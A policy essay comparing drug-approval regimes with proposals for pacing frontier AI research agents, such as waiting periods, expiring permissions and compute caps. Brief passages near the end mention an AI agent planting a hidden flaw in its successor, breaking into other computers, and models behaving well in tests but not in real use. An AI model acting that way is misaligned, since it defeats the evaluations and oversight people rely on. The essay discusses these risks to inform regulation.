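*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025), on AI tools in medicine, gives accelerated approval and conditional authorisation as examples of adaptive regulation, in which regulators relax restrictions while no harm appears and restore them if it does. The drug record suggests that restoring restrictions is harder than relaxing them. For example, FDA refused Ocaliva full approval in 2024 but left it on sale until 2025. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) instead proposes a system based on FDA's staged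 review of new drugs, in which developers would deal with a regulator at each stage of building a model.

Another proposal, from aviation, is closer to an expiry date. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the documents that govern AI systems are valid forever by default. The paper proposes that each document state which events end its validity, how soon someone must recheck it even if none of those events occurs, and who is responsible for starting the check.

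Formal licensing looks unlikely in the United States for now. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled it out in July 2026. That September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

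### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced an experimental time rule at Anthropic. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

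Anthropic's rule sets a wait before a model is used, but the company does not have to show anything on day 15, and nobody has to approve the model's use. From then on, use continues by default until someone stops it, as under US accelerated approval. An expiry date lets the model start work but requires a new decision for use to continue. Regulators could use both, with safety tests during the wait and a limited term afterwards.

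Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that using the 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add up to only 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from ones that humans cannot stop.

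### Which lessons carry over

The default rule, which determines whether a permission continues or ends if nobody acts, probably matters most. When US cancer indications lost their approval after a failed trial, the withdrawal came a median of 1.6 years after the results. The Japanese makers of HeartSheet and Collategene, by contrast, had to apply again, and both products lost their approval. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company's internal use of a dangerous model. That power would be useful, but officials would have to find the problem and then build a case. An expiry date would require the company to justify continuing. This advantage may be larger for AI than for drugs, because outsiders can see which drugs are on sale but not what an agent does inside a laboratory.

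A regulator would also have to decide what expires. AI companies replace their models within months, so if a six-month permission covers a single model, a company could keep switching to a new model and starting a new term before the old one ends. Confirmatory testing of Folotyn similarly started over after the drug had been on the market for five years. It would be better to permit an activity, such as letting agents choose and run experiments, and keep the same end date when the model changes.

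Changes to the model would still need some control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes how drug makers in the EU and UK can notify regulators of minor changes to a medicine but need advance approval for major ones. The same rule could work for AI, although it would be difficult to separate minor changes from major ones. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

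Companies should start work on the evidence before the permission begins. Withdrawn cancer approvals lasted a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. For AI, this would mean agreeing on the tests, pass marks and outside evaluators in advance. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Setting pass marks early would also prevent a company from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results, as Pepaxto's maker tried to do.

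Extensions should have a limit. Translarna stayed on the European market for ten years under a conditional authorisation because regulators could keep renewing it. Japan's ministry can extend a time-limited approval by at most three years. To cover mishaps without making lateness routine, an AI regulator could allow one extension of perhaps a month and publish the reason.

The European and Japanese rule on pending applications, which keeps a drug on sale until regulators decide, would work badly for AI research agents. Under this rule, Stemirac's approval ran more than nine months past its end date. The same overrun would extend a six-month AI permission to more than 15 months. The rule protects patients, but stopping a research agent would not interrupt anyone's treatment. The company can go back to its human researchers, or to an older model that it still has permission to use. Use could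 therefore stop on the expiry date, provided that the regulator also has a deadline, so that officials could not end a permission by ignoring the application.

Stopping would still slow research, which could harm people nobody can name in advance. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he describes how his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

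Under an expiry date, a company that delayed its tests would lose its permission, whereas Makena's makers kept selling the drug for 30 months while they fought its withdrawal. The company would have a good reason to finish its tests, but also to press for extensions, since it could lose ground to competitors. Häggström notes that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer waits without guarantees that rivals will do the same. Companies would probably resist expiring permissions for the same reason unless the law bound all of them.

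AI research agents would also face fewer outside checks than drugs do. Doctors had cut their use of Avastin for breast cancer by 63% before the FDA's final decision, and Medicare's refusal to pay for most patients kept Aduhelm's use low. The company that builds a research agent also uses it, profits from it and collects most of the evidence about it.

Two proposals would give outsiders more information about AI companies. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends incident reporting run by a regulator and modeled on the systems that collect reports of drug side effects, partly as a safeguard against companies that have reasons to hide problems.

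A company should be able to contest a refusal, but not keep using the agent while it does so. If use stopped during an appeal, the company would want a quick hearing. Emergency authorizations, which give makers no hearing, can be ended quickly but are hard to contest. FDA ended hydroxychloroquine's after 11 weeks, and the vaccine makers could not easily challenge the agency's reasons in 2025. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions.

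### A six-month permission with evidence two months late

Suppose a company receives permission to use research agents from 1 January to 30 June 2027. It must submit its safety evidence by 31 May, which gives the regulator a month to decide. The company submits it two months late, on 31 July, and the regulator decides on 31 August.

| Default rule | If the evidence is good | If the evidence is bad |
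|---|---|---|
| Permission continues until the regulator ends it | No interruption | Use continues until mid-April 2028, if the dispute takes as long as Pepaxto's |
| Permission must be renewed | No interruption | Use continues until 31 December 2027, unless the regulator steps in earlier |
| Permission expires | Use stops for July and August | Use stops on 30 June 2027 |

In the second case, the company files an interim report on time and the regulator renews the permission for another six months, as European regulators often do. The third case is stricter than Japan's law, which makes exceptions for extensions and pending applications.

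A two-month delay adds a third to a six-month AI permission, but only about 2% to a seven-year drug approval. Rules that allow small delays for drugs would therefore be much looser if applied to such short AI permissions.

However, strict expiry also interrupts the use of safe agents. Suppose ten companies are each two months late, and one of them has an unsafe agent. Under strict expiry, the nine companies with safe agents lose a total of 18 months of use. Compared with renewal, strict expiry prevents six months of unsafe use. Strict expiry is the better rule if a month of unsafe use does more than three times as much harm as losing a month of safe use.

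If the regulator revoked a renewed permission as soon as it had assessed the bad evidence, strict expiry would prevent only two months of unsafe use, and the harm would have to be nine times as great to justify strict expiry. A renewable permission is much easier to defend if the regulator acts between renewals, as the European regulator did with Lartruvo. The share of drugs that fail is not evidence of how many agents would be unsafe, so the one-in-ten figure is only an illustration.

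### The case against the comparison

Drug regulators can tolerate some failures because a harmful drug mainly affects the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. About a quarter of the resolved US cancer approvals granted up to 2022 have ended in withdrawal, and the scheme may still have done more good than harm. An AI research agent, however, might build a hidden flaw into its successor or break into other computers, and ending its permission would not undo the damage. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. For risks of that kind, the evidence should be collected before the system is allowed to work.

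It is also unclear what evidence a company could submit. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to judge complicated arguments without firm principles, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Loose criteria would also make it easier for a regulator to favour one company over another.

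The drug record partly supports this objection. Lartruvo and Pepaxto lost their approvals after large trials gave unfavourable results, but Translarna stayed on the European market despite an inconclusive study. Japan was stricter with HeartSheet, whose study was also inconclusive, because the law required the manufacturer to show efficacy. AI regulators would probably face inconclusive results most of the time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that frontier AI lacks relevant safety standards like those carmakers already have.

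A good record during the permission would not be conclusive either. If serious incidents occur at random and at a constant rate, six months without one is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one every two months. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that training teaches advanced models to behave well in tests but not in real use. Drug trials do not have this problem, because a drug cannot change its effects in response to being tested.

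Test results could also go out of date before the permission ends, because AI keeps improving, whereas a drug remains the same substance throughout its trial. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, the newest models at the end of a six-month term could handle tasks almost three times as long as those at the start.

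Westover also objects to the timing, comparing a rule that stops only demonstrably dangerous models to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before the company had used it. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

Another alternative is to cap the computing power each company uses to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify this amount and that companies shift some of it to other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI progress, by a year.

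Neither alternative requires anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe, which is an advantage while the tests are poor. But someone still has to choose the length of the lag or the size of the cap, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a regulator must commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research will be. A lag also treats well-tested and untested models alike, so it gives companies no reason to produce better evidence.

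These objections rule out an expiring permission as the only safeguard for agents that could do irreversible damage. Such permissions are more promising for agents whose mistakes a company can detect and reverse, but the regulator would still have to refuse renewal when the evidence was inconclusive. If the regulator is unlikely to do that, a fixed lag would be safer because it does not depend on officials refusing renewal.
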